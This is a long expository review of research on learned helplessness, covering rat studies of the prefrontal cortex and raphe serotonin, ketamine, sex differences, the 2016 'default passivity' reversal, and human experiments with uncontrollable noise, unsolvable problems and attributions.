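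The researchers then activated the prefrontal cortex instead, by injecting picrotoxin, which blocks inhibition. They gave the rats the usual shocks. Yoked rats that received the drug had no control over the shocks, yet the next day they showed no deficit in escaping. Their raphe had stayed quiet during the shocks, as it normally does in rats with control.

In the two experiments, the rats' protection depended on whether the prefrontal cortex was active during the shock, not on whether they had control. The rats given muscimol had control and used it 100 times, but gained no protection. Those given picrotoxin were protected even though they had no control. These results are the main evidence behind Maier and Seligman's later reversal of their theory.

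The results also count against Church's objection to yoking. Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex controlled when each shock ended, so the shocks suited their sensitivity as well as they do in any rat with control, but these rats still failed to escape later. Yoked rats given picrotoxin received shocks timed by another animal, yet they later escaped normally. In this procedure, a poor match between an animal and its shocks is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure to escape.

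Drugs injected into the prefrontal cortex affect many cells besides those that connect to the raphe. To identify the connecting cells, Baratta and another team injected the raphe with a dye that traveled back along the incoming fibers and marked the cells those fibers came from. Controllable shock activated the marked cells more than uncontrollable shock did, specifically in the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's medial prefrontal cortex.

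### Two ways to learn the same action

A rat can learn to end a shock and still get no benefit from having done so. Baratta and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on animals working for food. Rats have two systems for learning an action. The goal-directed system tracks how an outcome depends on the action and what the outcome is worth. The habit system links the action to the surroundings where it succeeded and keeps no record of the outcome.

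Two rats may press a lever for food equally often, one from habit and the other because it wants the food. An observer could not tell them apart until something changes. If the experimenter begins to deliver food whether or not the rats press, the goal-directed rat presses less, while the habitual rat continues as before. The same happens if the food loses its value, perhaps because the rats have just eaten their fill.

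The two systems use different parts of the brain. Goal-directed learning depends on a loop that connects the prelimbic cortex, the dorsomedial striatum (an inner part of the striatum) and the mediodorsal thalamus, which sends signals back to the prelimbic cortex. Habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum, which lies further out, and on areas of the cortex that handle sensation and movement. A rat with a silenced prefrontal cortex could therefore still learn to turn the wheel by habit.

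If so, disabling the goal-directed system elsewhere in the loop should also remove the protection. Amat and others tested this by blocking NMDA receptors, which many forms of learning require, in either the dorsomedial or the dorsolateral striatum. Both groups of rats with control turned the wheel normally, since either system can learn the response. But blocking the receptors in the dorsomedial striatum removed the protection: the raphe responded as strongly as in yoked rats, and the rats had the usual problems afterwards. Blocking them in the dorsolateral striatum did not reduce the protection. In untreated rats, controllable shock also produced more Fos in the dorsomedial striatum but not in the dorsolateral striatum.

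It is less certain how the information gets from this loop to the raphe. The prelimbic cells that connect to the striatum are different from those that connect to the raphe, although the two kinds are mixed together in the same layer. Baratta and colleagues suggest that fibers from the thalamus reach both, and artificially activating the mediodorsal thalamus did activate the prelimbic cells that connect to the raphe. This supports the existence of a route but doesn't show that information about control normally travels along it.

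Another gap in the argument is that researchers identified the two systems mostly in animals working for food, and few have studied how they operate when an animal is escaping something painful. The blockade experiments show that protection depends on the brain regions that track contingency in the food tasks. A more direct test would be to let the shocks start ending on their own and see which rats stop turning the wheel. Control also does not protect female rats, which tend to learn to turn the wheel as a habit.

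### How earlier control protects

Maier's laboratory reproduced in rats the immunization that Seligman and Maier had found in dogs, and looked for its cause in the same circuit.

In the 2006 experiments by Amat and colleagues, rats received controllable shock, uncontrollable shock or no shock on the first day. A week later they all received 100 uncontrollable shocks, in a different apparatus for the behavioral experiments. During these shocks, the rats that had earlier had control released far less serotonin in the raphe than the others. They released about as little as rats that were controlling a shock, even though they could not end these shocks themselves. They also escaped normally the next day, while rats that had received uncontrollable shock on the first day had no protection.

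The researchers then injected drugs into the prefrontal cortex at different points in this sequence, usually with about eight rats per group. Besides muscimol, they used anisomycin, which stops cells from making new proteins and so interferes with forming lasting memories.

| Time of injection | Muscimol, which silences cells | Anisomycin, which blocks new proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controllable shock | Protection lost | Protection lost |
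| Just after the controllable shock | Protection kept | Protection reduced |
| Before the uncontrollable shock a week later | Protection lost | Protection kept |
| Before the escape test | Protection kept | Not tested |

The prefrontal cortex thus had to be active during both sets of shocks, but it had to make new proteins only around the time of the first. The simplest reading is that the first experience left a lasting change there, which the rat needed a working prefrontal cortex to use a week later. Anisomycin can also depress brain activity, but silencing the cells would not explain these results, because the drug should then have removed the protection when given before the later shocks, as muscimol did. In eight rats, muscimol injected two millimeters further forward or back also left the protection intact.

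The researchers gave another group muscimol before both sets of shocks to test whether the rats given it on only one day had formed a memory in one drug state that they could not retrieve in another. The group given it both times was not protected either.

Other experiments fit the idea of a stored change. Prelimbic cells become more excitable after controllable shock. Blocking NMDA receptors in the prefrontal cortex prevents immunization, as does blocking ERK, an enzyme that helps change connections between neurons, according to *Learned stressor resistance requires extracellular signal-regulated kinase in the prefrontal cortex*. And in rats that had controllable shock a week earlier, uncontrollable shock activates the prelimbic cells that connect to the raphe, which it doesn't do in other rats.

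Immunization does not require actual control either. When researchers activated the prefrontal cortex with picrotoxin during uncontrollable shock, the experience protected rats against the effects of uncontrollable shock a week later. Picrotoxin without shock gave no protection. It seems the connection changes only if the prefrontal cells are active while something bad is happening.

The protection also extends beyond shock. A rat that loses a fight to another rat normally releases a lot of serotonin in the raphe and later escapes poorly, but controllable shock a week earlier prevented both effects. The researchers ran the shock and the fight on different floors of the building, with different experimenters, so that little in the second situation could remind the rats of the first. In another experiment, rats that had controlled shock in adolescence, at 35 days old, were still protected as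 adults 56 days later.

Amat and colleagues compare the state of an immunized rat to an "illusion of control". Serotonin levels alone can't show that the rat expects anything, since the altered connection might quiet the raphe without any expectation. The immunized dogs' extra panel-pressing is some behavioral evidence of expectation, and a later experiment adds more. In it, rats competed for a single warm spot on a cold floor. Those that had controlled shock a week earlier held the spot longer and pushed back more often than rats that had never been shocked. Silencing the prelimbic cortex during the earlier shocks removed this advantage. Experience of control therefore seems to make rats more persistent as well as protect them from harm.

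### Ketamine

If the protection comes from a change in the prefrontal cortex, a drug that produces a similar change might protect rats that have had no experience of control. Ketamine is an anesthetic that, at lower doses, relieves depression in some patients within hours. In *Previous Ketamine Produces an Enduring Blockade of Neurochemical and Behavioral Effects*, Amat, Dolzani and colleagues (2016) gave rats one injection of ketamine two hours, one week or two weeks before uncontrollable shock.

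A day after the shocks, the researchers measured how long each rat spent exploring an unfamiliar young rat in three minutes. Shocks normally shorten this time only if the rat cannot control them. Rats that had received ketamine explored as much as unshocked rats, and waiting two weeks between the drug and the shocks did not weaken the effect. Ketamine also prevented almost all of the usual rise in serotonin in the amygdala. Ketamine has a half-life of about two and a half hours in human blood, so the drug itself could hardly have been acting two weeks later and must have caused some lasting change.

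That change appears to be in the prelimbic cortex. A tiny dose of ketamine injected there worked as well as an injection into the body. Silencing the region beforehand removed the benefit, but silencing the neighboring areas did not. After ketamine, uncontrollable shock also activated the prelimbic cells that connect to the raphe, as it does after an earlier experience of control. In later work, one dose still prevented the effects of shock a month afterwards.

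Ketamine protects rats, but it also blocks NMDA receptors, and blocking those receptors in the prefrontal cortex prevents control from immunizing rats. These findings seem to conflict. Dose may matter, because only 10 nanograms in the prelimbic cortex protected the rats, while 1, 100 and 1,000 did not. Baratta and colleagues also note that ketamine has several effects and that it activates prefrontal cells, including those that connect to the raphe. So ketamine and control may produce the same change in different ways.

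### Why the effect lasts two or three days

The same research offers an explanation for the recovery, which had been a problem for the original account since 1967. Serotonin cells in the raphe have receptors, called 5-HT1A receptors, that detect serotonin. When serotonin builds up around the cells, these receptors slow the cells' firing, and the serotonin level falls again.

During uncontrollable shock, serotonin stays high for so long that the receptors that limit its release become less sensitive to it. For some days afterward, events that would normally cause little or no release of serotonin cause a large one. In one experiment, five minutes with a young rat had this effect. A shock in the shuttle box also causes an exaggerated release, which makes the rat fearful and slow to escape. Within a few days the receptors regain their sensitivity, and the rat escapes normally. In rats that can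 control the shock, serotonin falls early in the session and the receptors never lose their sensitivity.

On this view, the test reveals a temporary vulnerability rather than a fading memory. It also explains why the effects vary, since the raphe sends serotonin to many regions and all of them receive too much. Immunization lasts longer because it depends on a stored change in the prefrontal cortex.

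Applying this explanation to the dogs is an inference from rats. It fits the dogs' recovery after 48 hours, but it doesn't directly explain why dogs that had four sessions of inescapable shock still failed a week later. Repeated sessions might keep the receptors insensitive for longer, or the dogs might have learned something after all.

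## The 2016 reversal and how well it holds

After the early experiments, Seligman turned to human depression and Maier retrained as a neuroscientist. Half a century after the dog experiments, they reconsidered their theory in light of the research on the raphe and the prefrontal cortex. Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, concluded that the original account "got it backward". Their argument has three premises:

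1. Prolonged shock excites serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, and this excitation is necessary and sufficient for the later passivity and fear.
2. The brain regions that excite these neurons do so equally whether or not the animal can end the shock.
3. If the animal can end the shock, a circuit that includes the prelimbic cortex detects this and inhibits the neurons.

They conclude that control makes the difference and that its absence adds nothing, so an animal doesn't have to learn to be passive.

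The claim of equal excitation is the easiest to doubt. It rests on the inputs that researchers had measured, none of which was stronger without control. But an unmeasured input might be stronger, and *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit Is Critical* noted that the important inputs had "received little study". *Basomedial amygdala activity in mice reflects specific and general aversion uncontrollability* describes activity in part of the amygdala that does follow the lack of control. That finding alone does not refute the revised account, since a region that control normally quiets would also be more active without control.

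In the new theory, default passivity requires no expectation. Expectation matters only after an animal has had control, when its brain responds to later shocks as if it could control them too. Even then, Maier and Seligman use "expectation" for what the circuit does, without claiming that the animal has a thought. People sometimes misunderstand the word "default". For example, *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review of housing for people who have experienced trauma, wrongly says that the theory holds that humans and animals expect by default to have no control.

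Maier and Seligman therefore keep much of the original account. Animals are sensitive to contingency, having control affects how they cope later, and they can come to expect control. Maier and Seligman give up only the claim that shocked animals learn they have no control and that this learning makes them passive the next day.

Maier and Seligman also speculate about how such a system evolved. Simple animals cannot sense danger from a distance and have few ways to respond, so most harm is beyond their control. If a quick defensive reflex fails, such an animal may do best to stop moving and save its energy for healing. Animals that later evolved the ability to control lasting threats would have needed a way to suppress this shutdown. The idea is plausible, but the rat experiments do not test it.

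### Why behavior could not settle the question

Maier and Seligman credit Minor, Dess and Overmier with reversing the theory before they did. That earlier version, in a 1991 book chapter, argued that stressors are harmful in themselves and that control blocks the harm.

For years nobody could test this idea against the original account. A direct test would need a group of animals whose shocks were neither controllable nor uncontrollable, which is impossible. Brain experiments came closer because researchers could disable the circuit that detects control.

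| Finding | Original account | Default passivity |
|---|---|---|
| Yoked animals fail later and animals with control don't | Expected | Expected |
| Earlier control protects against later uncontrollable shock | Expected | Expected |
| Forcing a passive dog to escape cures it | Expected | Expected, if the dog learns that it has control |
| The failure disappears within days | Needs an extra assumption | Expected, as serotonin receptors recover |
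| Rats that control the shock with a silenced prefrontal cortex fail later | Not expected | Expected |
| Yoked rats with an activated prefrontal cortex escape later | Not expected | Expected |

If control gives lasting protection, rats that could control earlier shocks should do better than rats that were never shocked. In the shuttle box the two groups usually did equally well, but Maier and Seligman now attribute this to the task. Unshocked rats learn to escape by the second or third trial, before much serotonin has built up, so the rats that had control can hardly do better.

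Other tests did show a difference. Rats that had controlled shock a week earlier acquired less fear in a new apparatus than unshocked rats did. In a 1983 experiment by Volpicelli and others, rats with earlier control learned to escape better than unshocked rats, and kept running for a long time when escape later became impossible. But the original account can explain these results too, because it always included the idea that animals can learn to expect control by experiencing it.

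The brain experiments could also fit the original account if a rat with a silenced prefrontal cortex turns the wheel but wrongly concludes that turning it is useless, and this belief makes it passive. But if rats need the prefrontal cortex to work out whether they have control, silencing it should also have stopped the yoked rats from learning that they had none, and they should have escaped better the next day. They did no better, though they had plenty of room to improve. A defender of the original account would have to suppose that rats use some other brain region to learn that they lack control.

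### Female rats

Until recently, almost all of these experiments used male rats. When Maier's laboratory tested females, control did not protect them. Baratta and colleagues report that females learned to end the shocks as well as males did, but afterwards were as fearful, as wary of other rats and as bad at escaping as their yoked partners. Control did not reduce the raphe's response either. Strictly speaking, these females show no helplessness effect, because control made no difference.

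The way females learned to turn the wheel seems to explain why control did not protect them. Controllable shock mainly activated the part of the striatum involved in habits, while in males it mainly activated the part involved in goal-directed learning. When researchers inactivated the habit system, females learned through the goal-directed system, and control protected them.

Dopamine may determine which system a rat uses. During controllable shock, dopamine in the prelimbic cortex rose only briefly in males but stayed high in females throughout the session and afterwards. High dopamine can impair the prefrontal cortex and strengthen habits by acting on D1 receptors. Blocking these receptors in the females' prelimbic cortex before the shocks shifted activity toward the dorsomedial striatum and made control over the shocks protective.

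These results support the circuit account. The untreated females ended shock after shock themselves, so they had little opportunity to learn that nothing worked. Under the original account, they should have escaped normally later. The researchers also restored protection by acting on two different parts of the brain, so the protection is less likely to have been a side effect of one drug.

In females, the connection between the prefrontal cortex and the raphe also seems to work. *Inhibition of a Descending Prefrontal Circuit Prevents Ketamine-Induced Stress Resilience in Females* found that a low dose of ketamine protected females from the effects of uncontrollable shock a week later. Stress hormones don't explain the difference between the sexes either. Levy, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns*, found that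 shock raised corticosterone in females' blood equally with and without control, as it does in males. The pattern in the brain differed from that in the blood.

The results also limit the account, because control protects a rat only if the rat learns it in a particular way. Researchers cannot tell how a rat learned by watching it turn the wheel. This makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher could explain any failure of protection afterwards by saying that the rat had acted from habit. Measurements of the striatum partly guard against this.

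The sex difference may also depend on the task. In food experiments, rats form habits more readily when a reward becomes available only after some time has passed than when it depends on how many times they press a lever. Females form habits especially fast on the time-based schedule, which Baratta and colleagues think the wheel task resembles. A task in which working harder brought quicker relief might therefore protect females too. Baratta and colleagues also say that nobody knows whether any of this applies to women.

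### Control over a stressor in people

The circuit is difficult to study in humans. Maier and Seligman estimate that the relevant part of the human raphe has about 50,000 serotonin neurons, too few for brain scanners to distinguish. In rats, perhaps 5% of the output cells in the relevant layer of the prelimbic cortex connect to the raphe. The human equivalent of the prelimbic cortex is also uncertain, although one candidate is Brodmann area 32, in the front of the anterior cingulate cortex. Human studies usually examine the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a large region with many other functions.

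In 2016, Maier and Seligman knew of only one human imaging study with a design comparable to theirs, by Kerr and others in 2012. People with a fear of snakes waited for a video of either snakes or fish. A signal showed whether they could avoid the video by pressing a button quickly enough. The experimenters adjusted the task so that people saw the videos equally often with and without control. Control over the snake videos made people less anxious while they waited and increased activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but control over the fish videos did not increase this activity. This fits the finding that activating the prefrontal cortex gives rats lasting protection only when something bad is happening.

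Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, came closer to the rat procedure. Their participants, who were paired, watched two circles move around a screen and received a mild shock with a loud buzz whenever the circles touched. One member of each pair could end the shock and noise by pressing a button repeatedly to turn a virtual wheel. The other received the same stressor and also pressed a button, but the presses had no effect on when the stressor stopped.

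The left anterior insula and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region involved in anxiety, differed most clearly among 24 brain areas chosen in advance. Both responded less when people had control. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed no clear difference. A nearby area, the medial frontal gyrus, was more active when people had control, but only in an exploratory analysis with a looser threshold. Skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, was about the same in both groups.

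The result for the bed nucleus does not fit easily with the revised account. In rats, the bed nucleus is one of the regions that excite the raphe, supposedly by the same amount with and without control, but in people control reduced its response. The prefrontal cortex might have caused this reduction, and brain scans cannot show exactly what signals the bed nucleus sent to the raphe. Still, control in people may work partly by reducing the excitation. Earlier human studies are inconsistent on even the basic effect. Limbachia and colleagues cite some in which control reduced the brain's response to a stressor and others in which it did so barely or not at all.

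*The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* studied passivity directly. People repeatedly exposed to unpleasant sounds they could not control tried less often to avoid them as the trials went on. When they later had control in a new situation, they tried more often again, and those whose behavior changed most had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This resembles the rat findings, but giving up was also reasonable while nothing worked, so the decline does not show whether people became passive by default or had learned that trying was pointless.

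### Unpredictability, smell and energy

A rat that can end a shock also knows when relief is coming. Jackson and Minor proposed that this explains the benefit of control. Each successful escape is followed by a period without shock, so the feeling of making the response becomes a safety signal and reduces fear. Yoked rats have no such signal, and on this view their greater fear makes them passive. In support of this, adding a light or tone at the end of each inescapable shock prevented the later failure. In *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype Between Stress-Enhanced Fear Learning* (2019), Conoscenti and Fanselow likewise report that the effect disappears if a cue signals the shocks, and they cite work suggesting that unpredictability is the real cause.

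Maier and Seligman reply that control and safety signals depend on different parts of the brain. Damage to the prefrontal cortex stopped control from protecting rats but left safety signals effective, and damage to the insula did the reverse. Control is therefore more than a safety signal. But the rats that received signals did not become passive even though they had no control over their shocks. Prolonged adversity without control therefore does not always produce passivity, and predictability seems to be a second way of preventing it.

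Unpredictability also can't be the whole explanation, at least in dogs. The first dogs that failed in Solomon's laboratory had heard a tone before every shock. As Baratta and colleagues point out, leaving out the tone did not change the result.

A finding about smell is harder to reconcile with the claim that passivity involves no learning. According to Conoscenti and Fanselow, shocked rats fail to escape in the shuttle box only if it smells like the place where they were shocked, usually because of urine and feces that build up during the day. If the experimenters clean one of the two places, the rats escape normally. If they clean both and add the same artificial odor to each, the rats fail again.

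An overexcited raphe should make a rat passive in a clean shuttle box too, since the rat still gets shocks there. The smell seems to matter because the rat has learned to associate it with danger, which is different from learning that its actions are useless. The finding therefore does not restore the original account, but it suggests that the failure a day later depends partly on learning. The smell might, for example, add enough fear to push the raphe's response over a threshold. Researchers have not tested whether the other effects of inescapable shock also depend on the smell.

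Minor later proposed a different kind of unlearned passivity, in which fear during the shocks uses up the rat's energy and the rat then stays still to save what is left. Giving rats glucose after the shocks prevented the later problems, and the theory also explains why rats recover within days. However, rats with a damaged amygdala still failed to escape even though they showed no fear, which counts against the theory. Even so, the theory shows that one can accept that the passivity is unlearned without giving serotonin the main role.

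Most of the evidence for the serotonin circuit comes from Maier's laboratory, using the same wheel and tail shocks. Maier and Seligman count a study as relevant only if it compares animals with and without control and tests them somewhere very different from where they received the shocks. Otherwise the animals might freeze because they are afraid of the place. These requirements are well justified, but they exclude many studies from other laboratories and leave few independent checks. The results may also vary between species. Control makes no difference to the hormonal stress response in rats, but Maier and Seligman acknowledge that experiments on dogs gave a different result.

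### Can people still learn that they are helpless?

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a critique of the reversal, argues that the rat experiments cannot rule out learned helplessness. One objection is that nobody has shown that the prefrontal cortex receives the same input with and without control. If the input differs, some other region might already have registered the difference.

The critique also argues that laboratory rats may never have expected control, whereas a person who fails one exam after another starts with some hope of success and then loses it. The critique therefore proposes giving subjects prolonged control, taking it away, and comparing them with yoked and untouched groups.

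The immunization experiments come close to this design, and they suggest the opposite outcome, since earlier control protected the rats. But repeatedly losing control in a situation where one's actions used to work might have a different effect from receiving uncontrollable shock a week after having control, so the proposed experiment would still be useful.

Maier and Seligman think the brain may detect a lack of control over milder problems, such as unpleasant noise or unsolvable puzzles, but that this detection does not cause the passivity seen after severe shock. Someone could therefore become passive through prolonged stress and also learn that a particular effort is useless.

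Not all researchers have adopted the reversal. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso still describe helplessness as something an animal learns from repeated failure to cope. Anil and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Toward Translational Mechanisms of Learned Helplessness*, propose instead that it may come from an overactive Pavlovian bias toward inaction, which is closer to default passivity.

### Lessons for therapy

In 2016, Maier and Seligman suggested that therapists should spend less time on past trauma and more on helping people expect control in the future. They described a young man who dreaded the anniversary of his admission to a psychiatric hospital. His therapist asked how he would celebrate it, and the two discussed his progress and his plans for the next year. In 2023, Baratta and colleagues argued that therapy should change how people think rather than teach them habits, because control protected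 rats only through the goal-directed system. Cognitive therapy, they reasoned, should therefore work better than behavior therapy.

The experiments establish neither conclusion. A reaction that was never learned can still respond to treatment, and talking about the past might help someone for reasons that have nothing to do with the raphe. The goal-directed rats became resilient by doing something and finding that it worked. Baratta and colleagues' example of behavior therapy is encouraging a rejected man to start dating again. The rats' experience resembles that at least as much as it resembles helping him dispute the thought that he is unlovable. They also say that goal-directed learning needs no conscious verbal thought, which weakens the argument for treating people by discussing their beliefs. Only trials with patients can show which treatment works better.

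## People given unsolvable problems

The idea that people become depressed partly because of what they expect came from a separate line of research on students, which began in the 1970s. Psychologists first copied the dog experiments, using loud noise in place of shock. The students' reactions varied much more than the dogs' had, and in 1978 Seligman and two colleagues revised the theory to make helplessness depend on how a person explained the failure.

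### Noise that would not stop

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, tested 96 psychology students in three groups of 32. A recording told two groups that they could do something to stop a piercing tone, which they then heard 30 times. Pressing a red button ended the tone for one group but did nothing for the other, whose tones each lasted five seconds. The third group went straight to the test.

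The test used a hand-sized version of the shuttle box, with a knob that slid from side to side. A red light came on for five seconds, followed by five seconds of the tone. Sliding the knob to the correct end stopped the tone, and the correct end changed on each trial. Over 18 trials, students whose button had not worked failed to stop the tone more than half the time, compared with 13% for students who had controlled the tone and 11% for those who had not heard it before.

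Hiroto did not give the first two groups the same amount of noise, though Maier and Seligman later wrote that he had. The students with control heard an average of 1.4 seconds of each tone, or 42 seconds in all, while those without control heard 150 seconds. Both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, so the extra noise is less likely to have caused the failures, but it could have.

Hiroto also looked at what students believed about control. He had chosen students with extreme scores on a locus of control questionnaire, which measures whether people think what happens to them depends on their own actions (internal) or on luck and other people (external). Before the test, he told half the students that stopping the tone depended on skill. He told the rest that he controlled the solution and they could only guess.

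Students with an external locus and students who thought they were guessing were slower to respond in the second half of the test. Each group prevented the tone on only about 3 of the 18 trials, compared with about 6 for their counterparts. Hiroto suggested that uncontrollable noise, an external locus and instructions that suggested guessing all produced the same expectation, that responding makes no difference. However, neither the questionnaire score nor the instructions significantly affected how often students failed to escape, which Hiroto called the defining characteristic of helplessness. The students who thought they were guessing may also have had a sensible reason to respond more slowly, since someone who believes a task is a guessing game has little reason to look for a rule.

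### From noise to anagrams

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, matched the noise properly and tested whether failing at one kind of task would impair performance on a very different kind. They ran four experiments at the same time, each with 24 students in three groups of eight.

In two of the experiments, students first heard 45 loud tones. Four presses of a button ended the tone for one group but did nothing for a yoked group. A green light meant that the student had stopped the tone, and a red light meant that it had stopped by itself. The experimenters asked a third group only to sit and listen to the same tones.

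In the other two experiments, students first worked on problems using cards that each showed two patterns, which differed in letter, color, size and border. The student had to work out which feature, such as a square border, the experimenter had picked as correct. In the unsolvable version no feature was correct, and the experimenter followed a fixed list, saying "correct" on five of every ten cards whatever the student chose. After each problem, the experimenter told the student that the final answer was wrong. A third group just looked at the cards.

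The later test was either the hand shuttle box or a set of 20 anagrams, such as IARDT for "triad". All the anagrams were scrambled in the same order, so a student who noticed the pattern could solve the rest almost at once.

| Earlier task | Later test | Effect of having had no control |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Escaping noise | More failures, and slower to learn to escape |
| Noise | Anagrams | More failures, but no significant delay in finding the pattern |
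| Three unsolvable problems | Escaping noise | More failures, and slower to learn to escape |
| Three unsolvable problems | Anagrams | No significant effect |
| Four unsolvable problems | Anagrams | Worse performance |

Hiroto and Seligman ran the repeat in the last row, with 24 more students, because the version with three problems had found no effect. Three failures may have been too few. But with eight students per group, the repeat could also have succeeded by chance, particularly as Hiroto and Seligman's statistical test made it easier to confirm the result they had predicted.

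They also replaced six students who had not solved all of the solvable problems. This may have made control look more helpful than it was, as with the two dogs that Seligman and Maier dropped. The replacements can't explain the whole effect, because the students who only looked at the cards were not selected this way, and they too did better in the shuttle box than the students with unsolvable problems.

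Hiroto and Seligman thought these results ruled out the explanations based on movement, because learning to hold still or to press a button in a certain way should not make someone worse at anagrams. Their reasoning seems right for the students, but it doesn't show what had happened in the dogs.

The cause of the students' failures is less clear. On a questionnaire, the students without control tended to agree that they couldn't solve the first task and that nobody could, with average ratings between 4.3 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale. But they did not report trying less hard than the other students on the first task or on the test. The original account predicts that they would lose the motivation to try. If their reports were accurate, they had not, though people may not be good judges of their own effort.

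The students might also have concluded, reasonably, that an experimenter who had just set one impossible task might well set another. Hiroto and Seligman acknowledged that the students had seen both tasks as part of the same experiment, and that nobody knew whether the effect would carry over outside the laboratory.

### Students who tried harder

*Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1985), a reprint of a 1978 article, collects findings that the original account could not explain. In one experiment by Roth and Kubal, students signed up for two apparently separate studies held on the same day. All of them failed at the first. Those told that it was a good predictor of college grades then did badly in the second, while those told that it was only an experiment in learning did better.

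Tennen and Eller gave students a series of unsolvable problems and described them as getting either easier or harder. Students who thought they had failed at easy problems later did badly on anagrams in what they took to be an unrelated study. Those who thought the problems were hard did better on the anagrams than they otherwise would have. According to the original account, both groups should have learned the same thing, because their answers had made no difference to their success.

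A second difficulty was that helplessness varies widely in how far it spreads and how long it lasts. Abramson and her colleagues described an accountant who loses his job. He may stop looking for work and put off his tax return but otherwise carry on as before, or he may also neglect his children and avoid his friends. The original account allowed for helplessness to spread to similar situations and for people to gradually forget it, but it could not predict which response the accountant would have.

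The original account also had trouble explaining self-blame. Depressed people often hold themselves responsible for their failures, and critics asked how people could feel responsible for something they believed they couldn't control. The trouble arose because the account defined an outcome as uncontrollable if nothing the subject did would change it. This definition doesn't distinguish a problem that nobody can solve from one that everyone else in the class can solve.

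The same confusion affects an experiment that Maier and Seligman described in 1976. Students sorted cards within a time limit that the experimenter secretly controlled, so that they succeeded or failed according to a plan. Before each trial, they rated their chances of success. Students who had earlier heard inescapable noise hardly changed their ratings after a success or a failure, as if they thought the result was luck. Yet on questionnaires in similar studies, helpless students attributed as much importance to skill in the task as other students did. The helpless students may have thought that the task took skill and that they had none.

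By 1978 other researchers had argued that such ratings depend mainly on whether people think the cause of their success or failure will last. Abramson and colleagues accepted this and stopped treating the ratings as a direct measure of helplessness.

### One failed exam, eight explanations

In the new version of the theory, people who find that nothing they do works ask themselves why. Their answer, which psychologists call an attribution, affects whether, when and where they expect to be helpless again. As in the original account, this expectation makes them passive and slow to learn.

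Abramson and her colleagues divided helplessness into two kinds, universal and personal. A father whose child has an incurable leukemia is universally helpless when he comes to believe that neither he nor anyone else can save the child. A student who studies constantly, hires tutors and still fails may decide that he is stupid. His helplessness is personal because he believes that other people in his position could pass. Both may give up, but Abramson and her colleagues predicted that only the student would think less of himself. People in his situation compare themselves with their peers, so a struggling graduate student in mathematics takes no comfort from the fact that most people can't do topology.

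Attributions can differ in three ways. The cause may be internal (something about the person) or external, stable (likely to last) or unstable, and global (affecting many parts of life) or specific to one part.

Their main example was an entrance exam for graduate school. Suppose a student thinks she has just done badly on the math test. The verbal test is in an hour, and she can retake the math test in a few months. If she decides she isn't intelligent, she has named an internal, stable and global cause. She should then expect to fail both the verbal test and the retake, which should make her do worse on them, and she should also think less of herself. None of this follows if she decides she got an unlucky version of the math test.

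| Her explanation | Type of cause | Worse on the verbal test? | Worse on the math retake? | Lower self-esteem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not intelligent | Internal, stable, global | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I'm exhausted | Internal, unstable, global | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| I have no ability in math | Internal, stable, specific | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| I'm fed up with math problems | Internal, unstable, specific | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |
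| This company's tests are unfair | External, stable, global | Yes | Yes | No |
| Today is an unlucky day | External, unstable, global | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| This company's math tests are unfair | External, stable, specific | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| I got an unlucky version of the math test | External, unstable, specific | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No |

These are predictions about what she will expect, and later events can change her mind. If she finds the verbal test easy, or hears that everyone did badly in math, she may no longer expect to fail the retake.

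It is hard to see why a student who blames exhaustion, or who is fed up with math, should think much less of herself, as the theory predicts. Her explanation may also be true, and if she is exhausted, she will probably do badly on the verbal test whatever she expects. This makes it hard to tell from real exams whether an explanation caused the poor performance. Experiments that give people a false explanation are more useful for this reason.

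Lack of effort fits the scheme badly too. A student who thinks she failed because she didn't study believes that studying would have worked, so she doesn't consider herself helpless. This matters because some of the best-known evidence is about effort. The psychologist Carol Dweck found that students who had learned to blame their failures in math on not trying hard enough did better than those who blamed a lack of ability. Abramson and her colleagues pointed out that effort is an unstable cause. But students can also control their effort, and believing that they had control might have helped them.

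### Experiments that changed the explanation

By 1978 only a few experiments on adults had tried to change people's attributions. For *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman gave depressed and nondepressed students unsolvable problems and then anagrams. The depressed students did much better on the anagrams when they blamed the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. According to Abramson and her colleagues, the nondepressed students did equally well whichever they blamed.

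The theory predicts the result for the nondepressed students, since personal and universal helplessness should impair performance equally. The result for the depressed students is harder to explain, but the theory can account for it if blaming the problems also made the failure seem more specific. Students who think only that these problems are hard have little reason to expect failure on the next task. Abramson and her colleagues admitted that earlier studies had often mixed up whether people blamed themselves with how specific they thought the cause was.

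Two other studies, by Hanusa and Schulz and by Wortman and others, led some people to believe that they were personally helpless and others to believe that everyone was. Neither group did worse afterwards, but neither did people who had simply had no control. Abramson and her colleagues therefore suggested that the tests had not been sensitive enough. They may have been right, but the basic effect in people may also be weak or depend on conditions that nobody had identified.

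Teasdale found that remembering past successes stopped people from blaming themselves for a failure as effectively as real success did, but only real success improved their performance. This supports the claim that self-blame does not cause the poor performance. Abramson and her colleagues thought that real success must have made the failure seem more specific. But nobody had measured this, and solving a problem also gives people direct evidence that trying works.

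### Fighting back and saving face

In 1975, Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed a simpler explanation for the mixed results. They argued that people who expect to have control first respond to losing it with reactance, an urge to get it back. People give up only after repeated failure convinces them that they have lost control. A little failure should therefore make people try harder, and a lot should make them passive.

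Abramson and her colleagues similarly wrote that people might try harder before they decide they are helpless, or might make up for the experience once they have left the situation. But both proposals can explain almost any result. If students do better after failing, this can be explained by saying they had not yet given up hope, and if they do worse, by saying they had. To test either proposal, researchers have to measure what people expect before seeing how they perform.

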